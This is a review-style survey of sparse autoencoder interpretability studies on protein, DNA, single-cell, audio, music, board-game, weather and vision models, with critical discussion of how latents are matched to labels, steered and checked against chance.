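In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each layer produces vectors of length 320, which they expanded to 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with reviewed labels for things such as binding sites and zinc fingers.

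For each latent and concept, they chose a threshold above which the latent counted as "on" and calculated two numbers. Precision is the share of "on" positions that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled regions, or domains, in which the latent is on at least once. The match score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is measured by domain, not by amino acid, because a latent may detect only a small part of a domain. For example, one latent was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the latent's recall was 0.011 by amino acid but 1 by domain.

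Simon and Zou tried five thresholds on 25,000 proteins and kept the best. A pair counted as a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 on those proteins and on another 25,000.

| | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 |
| Units matching a concept, best layer | 2,548 | 46 |
| Share of units | 25% | 14% |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, reports 2,309 latents instead of 2,548, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The difference hardly affects the comparison.

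Matching latents outnumbered matching neurons 55 to 1, but latents outnumbered neurons 32 to 1 overall, so a latent was less than twice as likely as a neuron to match a concept. The wider range of concepts matched by latents is more impressive, although a larger set of units also has more chances of matching a rare concept. Testing 10,240 random directions would show how much of the improvement comes simply from having more units.

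The comparison may also understate how well the neurons match concepts. These neurons are entries of the residual stream, which can be negative, but the test only checked whether high values matched a concept. The test would have missed an entry that represented a concept by becoming strongly negative.

A match doesn't show that a latent is monosemantic either. A latent that is on somewhere in every labelled domain can pass with a precision just above one-third, so nearly two-thirds of its active positions could lie outside the labelled regions. For example, three latents matched the label for a particular kind of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped protein structure. One responded almost exclusively to that kind, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 but responded to beta barrels more generally.

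Many latents also matched the same concept. The 2,548 latents matched at most 143 concepts, an average of about 18 latents per concept. Some of these latents represent useful distinctions. For example, three latents for kinases, a family of enzymes, were active at different places around the binding site. But the total number of matches depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides each concept.

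Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained autoencoders on ESM-2's residual stream. Their interpretable latents corresponded to parts of proteins ranging from small structural elements to entire domains, which agrees with Simon and Zou's results.

### Are neurons in protein models polysemantic?

Simon and Zou conclude from the difference in matches that ESM-2 stores most concepts in superposition. This evidence is indirect because a neuron that matches no label might respond to several unrelated things, respond to one thing that Swiss-Prot does not label, or contribute a small part of a single feature. Simon and Zou don't present a protein equivalent of the cat and car neuron.

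Gujral and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on two kinds of ESM-2 vectors, one for each amino acid and one for the whole protein. According to Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the study found strong associations between latents and the functions that databases list for proteins. MIT CSAIL's news article about the study, *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, explains that each of a model's 480 or so neurons responds to multiple features, and that expanding them to 20,000 units helps separate these features. The article presents this as the reason for using an autoencoder, not as a neuron-by-neuron measurement.

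Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *ProtSAE* that the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on protein models are often polysemantic, mixing several concepts. They used biological labels during training to separate the concepts, and found the resulting latents more interpretable. But because the labels shaped the latents, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the protein model itself represents the concepts separately.

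To test this directly, a researcher could choose one neuron, find two unrelated labels among its strongest activations, and edit the protein to remove each in turn. This should be easier than with photographs because the researcher can replace a single amino acid and leave the rest of the sequence unchanged.

### Do the latents affect a protein model's predictions?

Simon and Zou steered three latents that respond to a repeating pattern in collagen-like proteins, where every third amino acid is glycine. When they raised these latents at one glycine and hid the amino acid three places later, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Latents that respond to glycine regardless of the pattern affected only the position where they were raised. In longer sequences, the pattern latents' effect lasted several repeats but faded by about the fifth.

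This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses these latents to continue the pattern. But Simon and Zou tested only a few short or repetitive sequences and chose glycine repeats because the result was easy to measure. They say steering more complex properties remains difficult.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) compares latents with laboratory measurements. It first matches latents to labelled parts of proteins, such as an enzyme's binding site. It then changes one amino acid and counts the positions where a matched latent's activation falls below its normal level. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory.

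The autoencoder was trained without the laboratory results, so this is stronger support than another match with a database. But a harmful mutation might disturb ESM-2's activations in general, and then unmatched latents could predict the damage just as well.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, which ESMFold uses to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It used Matryoshka autoencoders, whose nested groups of latents suit proteins because small motifs form part of larger domains. Simon and Zou expect that predicted structures could make the effect of steering easier to measure. Checking that an edit has left a protein's other properties intact would still be hard.

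### Evo 2's latent for viral DNA

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on vectors from layer 26 of Evo 2. The vectors came from a billion DNA letters, half from bacteria and other organisms without cell nuclei and half from organisms with them. Goodfire, the company that helped train the autoencoder, identifies layer 26 as a StripedHyena layer in *Interpreting Evo 2* and chose it because it seemed to have the most interesting biological features. The result shows that useful latents can come from a layer that isn't a standard transformer layer, but it doesn't show which kind of layer works better.

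Brixi and colleagues started with a biological concept and looked for latents that were more active on sequences containing it. One of their best examples, latent 19746, was active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA.

The latent was also active on CRISPR spacers. These are short pieces of DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA, and the latent remained active. Memorised viral sequences alone therefore can't explain the activity, and the surrounding repeats must have contributed.

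This test also makes the latent harder to interpret. The latent may represent foreign DNA in general, in which case it is monosemantic with a broader meaning than "prophage". Or it may respond to both viral genes and the layout of a CRISPR array, which would make it polysemantic. The scrambled spacers don't distinguish between these explanations.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the latent independently on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing the signal and merging nearby regions, they compared it with other methods on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

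| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 latent | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, an established detection tool | About 0.79 |

One latent did almost as well as a classifier trained specifically to separate viral from bacterial DNA, which is impressive. Its errors still matter, because the label "prophage" fits much better in some genomes than in others, a difference that testing a few selected genomes would not have revealed.

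### Genes, protein shapes and mutations

Other Evo 2 latents correspond to the structure of genes. In human genes, the parts that end up in the final message, called exons, are separated by introns, which the cell removes. Brixi and colleagues found latents for protein-coding regions, introns, the first letters of an exon and its last letter.

They then applied these latents to the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and report that they mapped its exons and introns. This shows that the latents aren't specific to human genes. However, mammoths are closely related to elephants, so if Evo 2 had trained on elephant DNA, a more distant species would be a harder test.

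Evo 2 also has latents for alpha helices and beta sheets, two common shapes within proteins. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA sequences, so it must have learned patterns in DNA that go with these shapes. Brixi and colleagues displayed the latents' activations on AlphaFold 3's predicted structures of two proteins. Both examples look convincing, but they don't show how often the latents are right.

The test for harmful mutations was better controlled. Brixi and colleagues introduced various mutations into thousands of human coding sequences themselves, so they knew exactly how the sequences differed. Some were frameshifts, which insert or delete one letter of DNA. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so a frameshift changes how they read everything after it. A second autoencoder, trained only on organisms with cell nuclei, had a latent that was more active after frameshifts and mutations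 that end a protein too soon than after milder mutations.

These tests mostly concern what activates a latent. Goodfire reports early signs that steering could help design new protein structures, but says this is considerably more complex than steering a language model.

### Models of single cells

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with 32 active latents per gene and an expansion factor of 4. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) had earlier looked for interpretable concepts in similar models.

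For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with known groups of genes more than expected. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's latents and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched at least one group. The matched groups included genes for cell division, DNA repair and the cell's internal skeleton.

Kendiukhov presents two further results as evidence of massive superposition, but neither is convincing:

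- Only 0.2 per cent of Geneformer's latents lined up with the 50 directions along which its activations varied most. However, 50 directions can't line up with more than a small fraction of the 4,608 latents in each layer, whether or not there is superposition.
- Geneformer appears to store 82,525 features in 1,152 dimensions. This total adds together 18 layers, each with its own activation vectors. Within one layer there are at most four latents per dimension, which is the expansion factor that Kendiukhov chose.

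Ablation gave more useful evidence. Kendiukhov set each of 50 well-labelled Geneformer latents to zero and compared the effect on genes in its labelled group with the effect on other genes. The median effect was 2.36 times as large on the labelled group, and for six latents it was more than ten times as large. Some of this difference comes from the test itself, because a latent gets its label from the genes where it is most active, and ablation directly changes the activations only where the latent is active.

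The same test on scGPT found no difference, with a median ratio of 0.98. But the original activity values had not been saved, so Kendiukhov gave every gene a value of 1. This result is therefore weak evidence about how scGPT uses its latents on real cells.

The most important test concerned transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. For 92 of the 100 genes tested, this changed at least one Geneformer latent. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors changed latents that matched the genes they are known to control.

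Kendiukhov then trained another autoencoder on cells from several tissues, in case the original cell line had too little variety. The number of factors with a match rose to 5 of 48. Five factors gained a match and three lost one, which looks more like chance variation than a clear improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which.

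This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. There were only 20 altered cells per gene, and an average of 2.54 latents changed, so few latents could match. The database of known targets is also incomplete. Both autoencoders in the comparison had the same design. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary might find features that this one missed.

*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) also applies the method to a model of microscope images of tissue. Such models resemble the vision models in that a gene database can't label the parts of an image, so experts or cell-counting programs must.

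### How many matches could be chance?

Biological databases make the tests more objective, because other people chose the labels before anyone trained the autoencoder. In image studies, people often look at a latent's top images and invent a label to fit. But with thousands of latents and hundreds of labels, some pairs can match by chance. In one ESM-2 layer, Simon and Zou compared 4.4 million pairs of latents and concepts, at five thresholds each.

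To rule out chance matches, the researchers required each match to hold on a second set of proteins, which removes most accidental ones. They also shuffled ESM-2's weights, trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model and repeated the matching. None of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds each matched one type of amino acid. The Swiss-Prot matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, while latents for single amino acids can come from the input alone.

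The second set of proteins is a less demanding test than it seems, because Simon and Zou divided the proteins at random and close relatives could appear in both sets. A latent that responded to one protein family could pass without detecting the labelled structure in other families. *From conservation scores to language models* describes the standard remedy in biology, which is to keep similar sequences in the same set.

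Kendiukhov's matches are harder to interpret. A statistical correction limits false matches, but a latent needed only one significant match among all the terms in five databases to count as matched. Genes that are active together often have related functions, so a latent could match a term even if it only reflected patterns in the raw data. Repeating the analysis on a Geneformer model with shuffled weights would help show what the trained model adds.

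Incomplete databases cause the opposite error, making correct latents look wrong. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 regions that genome models had flagged as viral but that were not labeled viral in the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak viral signals or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA.

### Have any latents led to new biology?

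The example closest to a confirmed finding is a label missing from Swiss-Prot. One of Simon and Zou's latents responds to a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. The latent was highly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains a Nudix motif.

This shows that a latent can help correct a database, but the motif was already on record elsewhere. Reviewers at PREreview, a site for reviews of early research papers, asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would also have found the motif. Simon and Zou also used a latent to suggest binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. These suggested sites were not in the database and still need to be tested.

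## Does it work in models of sound, board games and control?

Sparse autoencoders find recognisable latents in models of speech, music, board games and the weather. Board games provide the strictest test because the rules determine what is true of every position. In board-game models, the autoencoders miss much of what the network represents. In one game-playing network, single neurons were at least as easy to interpret as the latents.

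### Are neurons in audio models polysemantic?

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, has a transformer encoder that turns sound into a sequence of vectors. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) reports what MLP neurons in the smallest version respond to, based on the two-second clips that activated each one most. It labels 40 of the first 50 neurons in one layer, usually with a speech sound such as "m" or "w".

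At weaker activations, some of these neurons also responded to other sounds. Neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". The post calls them polysemantic, but the evidence is weak because people make the sounds in each group in nearly the same way. Each neuron may just detect a broader class of sound.

In *AND*, Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) studied neurons in audio classifiers more systematically. They used a captioning model to describe the clips that activate a neuron most, and a language model to summarise what the descriptions have in common. They conclude that training on unlabelled sound tends to make neurons polysemantic, while training with labels gradually narrows what each neuron responds to.

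In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found neurons in a general-purpose audio model that were specific to certain classes but also responded across categories that shared a property, such as musical pitch. These neurons affected the model's classifications. A neuron that detects one pitch in many kinds of recording has a single meaning, though it would look polysemantic to anyone who sorted the recordings by source. The evidence about neurons is therefore more direct for audio models than for protein models, but it includes no example as clear as the cat and car neuron.

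### Naming a fiftieth of a second

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, which learns from unlabelled speech. They assumed that neurons are polysemantic, citing research on language models. Their main autoencoders had 6,144 latents, of which an average of 50 were active for each frame of sound.

A frame lasts only 20 milliseconds, too short for a listener to make much of. Aparin and colleagues named latents in several other ways:

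- They compared latents with the labels in sound collections. This turned up latents for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but none that reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.
- They lined up recordings with their transcripts and gave a latent the name of a phoneme (a basic speech sound) if that phoneme was present in more than half of its active frames.
- They averaged pictures of the sound around the moments when a latent was active. Two HuBERT latents marked the start and end of speech.
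- They joined a latent's active frames into longer clips for a captioning model to describe. This found latents for ringing alarms and birdsong, but described a latent for the sound "ba" as a man speaking.

In Whisper's last layer, at least one active latent was named after the correct phoneme in 92 per cent of frames. Some latents would match by luck, even though the test ignored activations below a threshold, because dozens were active at once and English has only about 40 phonemes.

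Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 latents, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, to make the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognisable. They had to remove more than 27 per cent before the other vowels became unrecognisable. The latents therefore separate the vowels to some extent, but no small group of latents encodes a vowel by itself.

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues compared seven audio encoders and found a similar difference between kinds of model. In CLAP-HTSAT, which learns to match sounds with captions, about eight latents on average carried the evidence for a label. Speech encoders spread the evidence over larger and more polysemantic sets of latents.

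### Steering Whisper away from imagined speech

Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these errors from the latents in the last encoder layer. They then took the 100 latents with the largest weights and shifted each one in the direction that predicted fewer errors. The first three columns of the table show how often Whisper detected speech in three collections of recordings without speech, and the last shows its word error rate on real speech.

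| Steering | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.2% |
| Baseline steering vector | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| Latents, strength 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Latents, strength 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

At strength 1, false detections fell by about 70 per cent, with little harm to transcription. The researchers chose the latents using FSD50K, so the improvement on the other two collections is good evidence that the effect is general. But at strength 3, Whisper could no longer transcribe speech. The baseline figures are for a single strength, so part of the latents' advantage may come from a larger shift. Because the method shifts 100 latents together, it doesn't test whether any single latent's label is accurate.

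### Music generators

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained 40 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music. They varied the model size, layer, expansion factor and number of active latents. They did not test MusicGen's neurons.

They kept only latents that were active in 1 to 25 per cent of the tracks. Of the roughly 1.1 million latents in all 40 autoencoders, 4,697 (about 0.4 per cent) passed. Most of the others activated too rarely. A rare latent could still be meaningful, but ten good examples of it would be hard to find.

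Playing ten ten-second clips for each of the 655 remaining latents would take 18 hours, so Singh and colleagues automated the labelling. They gave each latent's top ten clips to Gemini, Google's multimodal model, and separately to a set of music classifiers. They then used CLAP, a model that places sounds and text in one space, to score how well each label fitted. In a separate study, 80 participants chose the best label for a latent and rated their confidence in it. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' labels and 3.19 for Gemini's.

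Some latents matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums and baroque harpsichord. Others responded to sounds that a listener can hear but that have no standard name in music theory, such as a single sustained note on any instrument. A fixed list of labels would miss these latents, which is a reason to keep the open-ended method even though it is less reliable.

To test steering, the researchers gave MusicGen the prompt "Simple melody" and added one latent's direction at full strength. They counted a success if, by CLAP's similarity measure, the result was closer to the latent's top clips than the unsteered melody was. Depending on the autoencoder, 15 to 35 per cent of latents passed. This is low, because an unrelated change might raise the similarity about half the time. Steering at full strength may have spoiled many of the clips.

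The 50 most steerable latents did much better in a listening test. Ten people heard the unsteered melody, a version steered by the latent and a version steered equally strongly in a random direction, and picked the one closest to an example of the target. They chose the latent-steered version 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. So steering with some latents changes MusicGen's output as expected, but those 50 were the best of about 1,070.

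### Scoring latents against a chessboard

In all these studies, nobody knows which features the network has. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, came closer to knowing this by using two transformers trained on written records of board games, one on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. Both receive only a list of moves, yet a linear probe (a simple classifier trained with labels) can recover the position of nearly every piece from their activation vectors.

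Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, on vectors of length 512 from the sixth of eight layers. They cited earlier work for the claim that neurons are polysemantic and did not examine the neurons in these two networks. They scored the autoencoders in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes each property of the board, such as "knight on f3", finds the single latent that best detects it, and averages these latents' F1 scores.
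- **Board reconstruction** first finds every latent that is right at least 95 per cent of the time when it indicates a property. In new games, it predicts the property whenever any of those latents is active, then compares the whole predicted board with the real one.

Suppose a knight is on f3 in 20 positions. One latent is active in the 10 that also have a pawn on e4, and another is active in the other 10. Each latent is active only when the knight is on f3 but misses half of those positions, so its F1 is 0.67, and that is the knight's contribution to coverage. Reconstruction uses both latents and places the knight correctly in all 20.

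The table shows the best scores for the positions of pieces. The random control is an autoencoder trained on the same network with random weights.

| Game and measure | Random control | Autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

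The latents depend on what the networks learned. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares, because an autoencoder could guess these from how far the game had gone. Had they counted these pieces, an autoencoder on the first layer, which has little information about the board, would have scored 0.52 for reconstruction instead of 0.01.

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The sparsity goal encourages this because, when two pieces often appear together, representing them with one latent requires fewer active latents than representing each separately. The latents still preserve the information, but there might not be a separate latent for a knight on f3.

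The two measures also showed that autoencoders with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096. The two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, which are sparsity and how well the network performs with the reconstructions.

### What the autoencoders missed

Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for strategy. The table gives F1 scores for some of them, with the autoencoders' scores calculated by the reconstruction method.

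| Property of the position | Linear probe | Autoencoder | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

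Some of the high scores mean little. An autoencoder can score nearly as well on queens when applied to a random network, probably because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on. Check is also easy to detect, since the game record marks each one with a plus sign.

Pins and forks have the lowest scores, but the ability to give check is a clearer failure of the autoencoder. The probe also did poorly on pins and forks, so the network may not represent them as directions at all. The probe could detect the ability to give check, but the autoencoder mostly fails to isolate it. Its best single latent had an F1 of 0.54, hardly better than the 0.52 from the random control.

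A probe can also find a direction that the network never uses as a unit, so a mismatch with the probe doesn't always mean the autoencoder is wrong. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors autoencoders for studying Othello models, arguing that they give a better view of features built from several parts, while probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

Sparse autoencoders may also be poorly suited to board games, because every square has a state at every move and so many features are present at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found far denser latents in an Othello network than in language models. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

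*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looks for plans in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The rules of chess provide labels for positions but not for plans, so there is no comparable way to check the results.

### A game player with readable neurons

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a convolutional network that learned the game by trial and error. Each of its three main layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the maze. TopK autoencoders with expansion factors of 16 to 64 had latents for targets, solved boxes and the player's next move.

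Single channels represented all of these concepts, with F1 scores comparable to or higher than the latents'. For the player's next move, the latents scored 5.9 per cent lower on average. A linear probe using all the channels did about as well as one channel.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained how this kind of network uses its channels. A high value at a square in a channel means that a box there will be pushed in that channel's direction. The network builds its plan by extending these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

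The Sokoban network is the clearest case so far of a network that doesn't need an autoencoder. It also fits the superposition account, because a Sokoban player has to track only a few things per square, so its features may not have to share channels.

### Storms and robots

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and passes information between them. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) uses a TopK autoencoder to expand each point's vector from 512 numbers to 4,096 latents, with 32 active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) calls the original vectors dense and uninterpretable. That description is a reason to try an autoencoder, but it is not a test of the neurons.

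*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) tests whether GraphCast uses such latents. Amplifying a latent associated with convection (rising air) in forecasts of seven tropical cyclones reduced the error in sea-level pressure by between 2 and 75 per cent, with a median of 51 per cent. Changing a latent for low-level rotation of the air reduced the error by a median of 42 per cent.

These medians use the strength that worked best for each storm, which a forecaster could know only afterwards. They are good evidence that the latents influence the predicted intensity, but they don't show how much the method would improve a new forecast. Some other latents affected the forecast but followed GraphCast's mesh rather than anything in the atmosphere, so a search limited to latents with a physical meaning would have missed them.

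Researchers still only assume that robot-control networks have polysemantic neurons. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) and *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) both apply autoencoders to networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and give superposition as the reason.

### The same autoencoder, different labels

Almost the same autoencoder design works on 32 activations for a Sokoban square and 2,048 for a moment of music, but the resulting codes are not always sparse. Aparin and colleagues excluded EnCodec, a network that compresses sound, because its autoencoder used about as many latents as the original vector had dimensions.

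Naming and checking the latents is harder, and the method differs by field. Researchers can check a chess latent against the rules of the game and a weather latent against measurements, but they usually rely on another network's judgement to name a music latent. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by relating latents from EnCodec and other models to pitch, timbre and loudness. A computer can measure pitch and loudness directly from the sound, which it can't do for a label like "baroque harpsichord".

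## Do the features match concepts that people recognise?

Many latents in vision models match labels people have given to images, but simple classifiers trained on the same labels match them much better. A 2026 study measured the match using existing labels and edited photographs, and found that it depends on training. Another study from that year asked a language model to explain the latents and got mostly low scores, but many of its autoencoders were barely sparse.

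### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues judge how interpretable a latent is by how closely it matches something people have labelled. They used CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 312 attributes such as wing colour and bill shape, and COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four designs of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the final class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. In most of the autoencoders, about 32 latents were active per image.

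They count a latent as "on" when its value is above zero. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the images where it is on match the images that have a given label. The simplest method picks the single best latent for each label, but an autoencoder may split one concept among several latents. In their example, if one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly, neither matches the label "striped belly" well by itself.

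Their method, a form of matching pursuit, therefore builds a small group of latents for each label. Suppose that 10 of 100 bird photographs have the label "striped belly" and that the dictionary contains these three latents:

| Latent | Labelled images where it is on | Other images where it is on | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine streaks) | 6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B (broad bars) | The remaining 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
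| C (nearly a copy of A) | 5 of A's 6 | 0 | 0.67 |

The procedure works as follows:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the labelled images, giving more weight to precision than to recall. This is A.
2. Cross off the six images that A covers.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the four images left. This is B, since C covers none of them.
4. Count the group as on whenever any of its latents is on. Stop when another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

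The group of A and B is on in 11 images and correct in 10 of them, so its F1 is 0.95. Picking the two latents with the best individual scores would give A and C, whose F1 as a group is only 0.75.

The method works well here because A and B cover different kinds of striped belly. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' own version of the example, in which one latent responds to stripes and the other to bellies. A striped belly needs both, but the group is on when either latent is on, so it would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Some concepts that seem to be missing from a dictionary may therefore be present as combinations that this procedure can't form.

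### Editing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a label without representing the concept the label names. For COCO's "sports ball" label, the four images that most activated the matched latent were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball, so the latent may represent tennis in general.

To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. The generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as replacing a solid breast pattern with a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. Filtering left 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Some of the bird edits are probably faulty, because people checked only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged, whereas they checked every pair of scenes. In a blind check of 150 unflagged bird pairs, people rejected about 11 per cent.

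For each pair, the response of a group of latents is

δ = (group on after the edit) − (group on before the edit)

where "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0. Δ_add is the average response of the groups matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and Δ_rem is the average for the attribute that it removes. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

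Suppose the generator turns a plain belly into a striped one in four photographs. Suppose also that the "striped" group turns on in three of them and the "plain" group turns off in two, with no other changes. Then Δ_add is 0.75, Δ_rem is −0.5 and the TAPAScore is 1.25. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove things, so Δ_add is zero.

Some latents also responded to edits that shouldn't have affected them. Groups matched to other attributes switched on or off in about 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21 per cent seems like a lot when only one attribute has changed. This switching probably doesn't inflate the TAPAScore much, because random switches in opposite directions cancel out.

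### Trained autoencoders pass, but probes do better

The two controls, an untrained autoencoder and random activations, had clearly lower matching scores than the trained autoencoders, and their TAPAScores were almost zero. The matches therefore depend on what the autoencoder learned.

Even so, all the autoencoders matched the labels much less closely than linear probes did. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap for some properties of chess positions. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on the labels, but their success shows that the activation vectors contain information about these attributes that the autoencoders don't isolate.

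The individual failures have several causes. Few birds in CUB have purple underparts, and none of the top four images for that label showed one. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds were orange underneath, so the latents had captured the colour but not its location. In other cases the latents looked right and the human label was wrong.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors for birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For scenes, both measures improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 latents, after which the TAPAScore fell for three of the four designs. The matching scores already account for chance matches by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. A larger dictionary may also have more latents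 for things that merely accompany a label, as tennis accompanies a ball.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is sensible for small image collections but may not apply to autoencoders trained on millions of images. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and two of the designs reconstructed new bird pictures less accurately as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. The results also depended on the model. With DINOv2, the TAPAScore generally fell less, and Matryoshka autoencoders trained on birds responded best to the edits at the largest dictionary sizes.

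With CLIP, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries matched the bird labels best at 512 and 256 latents, fewer than the number of entries in CLIP's vector. A collection of bird photographs uses only a small part of what CLIP can represent, so this result need not count against superposition.

### Criticism of the monosemanticity score

Klotz and colleagues ran the same check on the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are. Averaged over all latents, the score was nearly the same for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Another common measure, of how well the latents preserve which images are close to one another, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

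Pach and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* to rate single units, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge. People also usually agreed with the score when two units were far apart on it, so it could rank units well even if its average is a poor measure of a whole autoencoder. However, Pach and colleagues also recommend averaging the score over a layer to judge an autoencoder's quality, so the criticism of the average does apply to one of the score's intended uses.

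*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Most active latents scored well above a baseline made by randomly shuffling the image vectors used to judge similarity. Beating an untrained autoencoder is harder, because even random weights tend to group similar images. But Klotz and colleagues' random activations should be about as easy to beat as the shuffled vectors, so the two studies partly conflict. The images may explain some of the difference, because any two photographs in CUB show birds, which leaves less room for a good latent to score above a random baseline.

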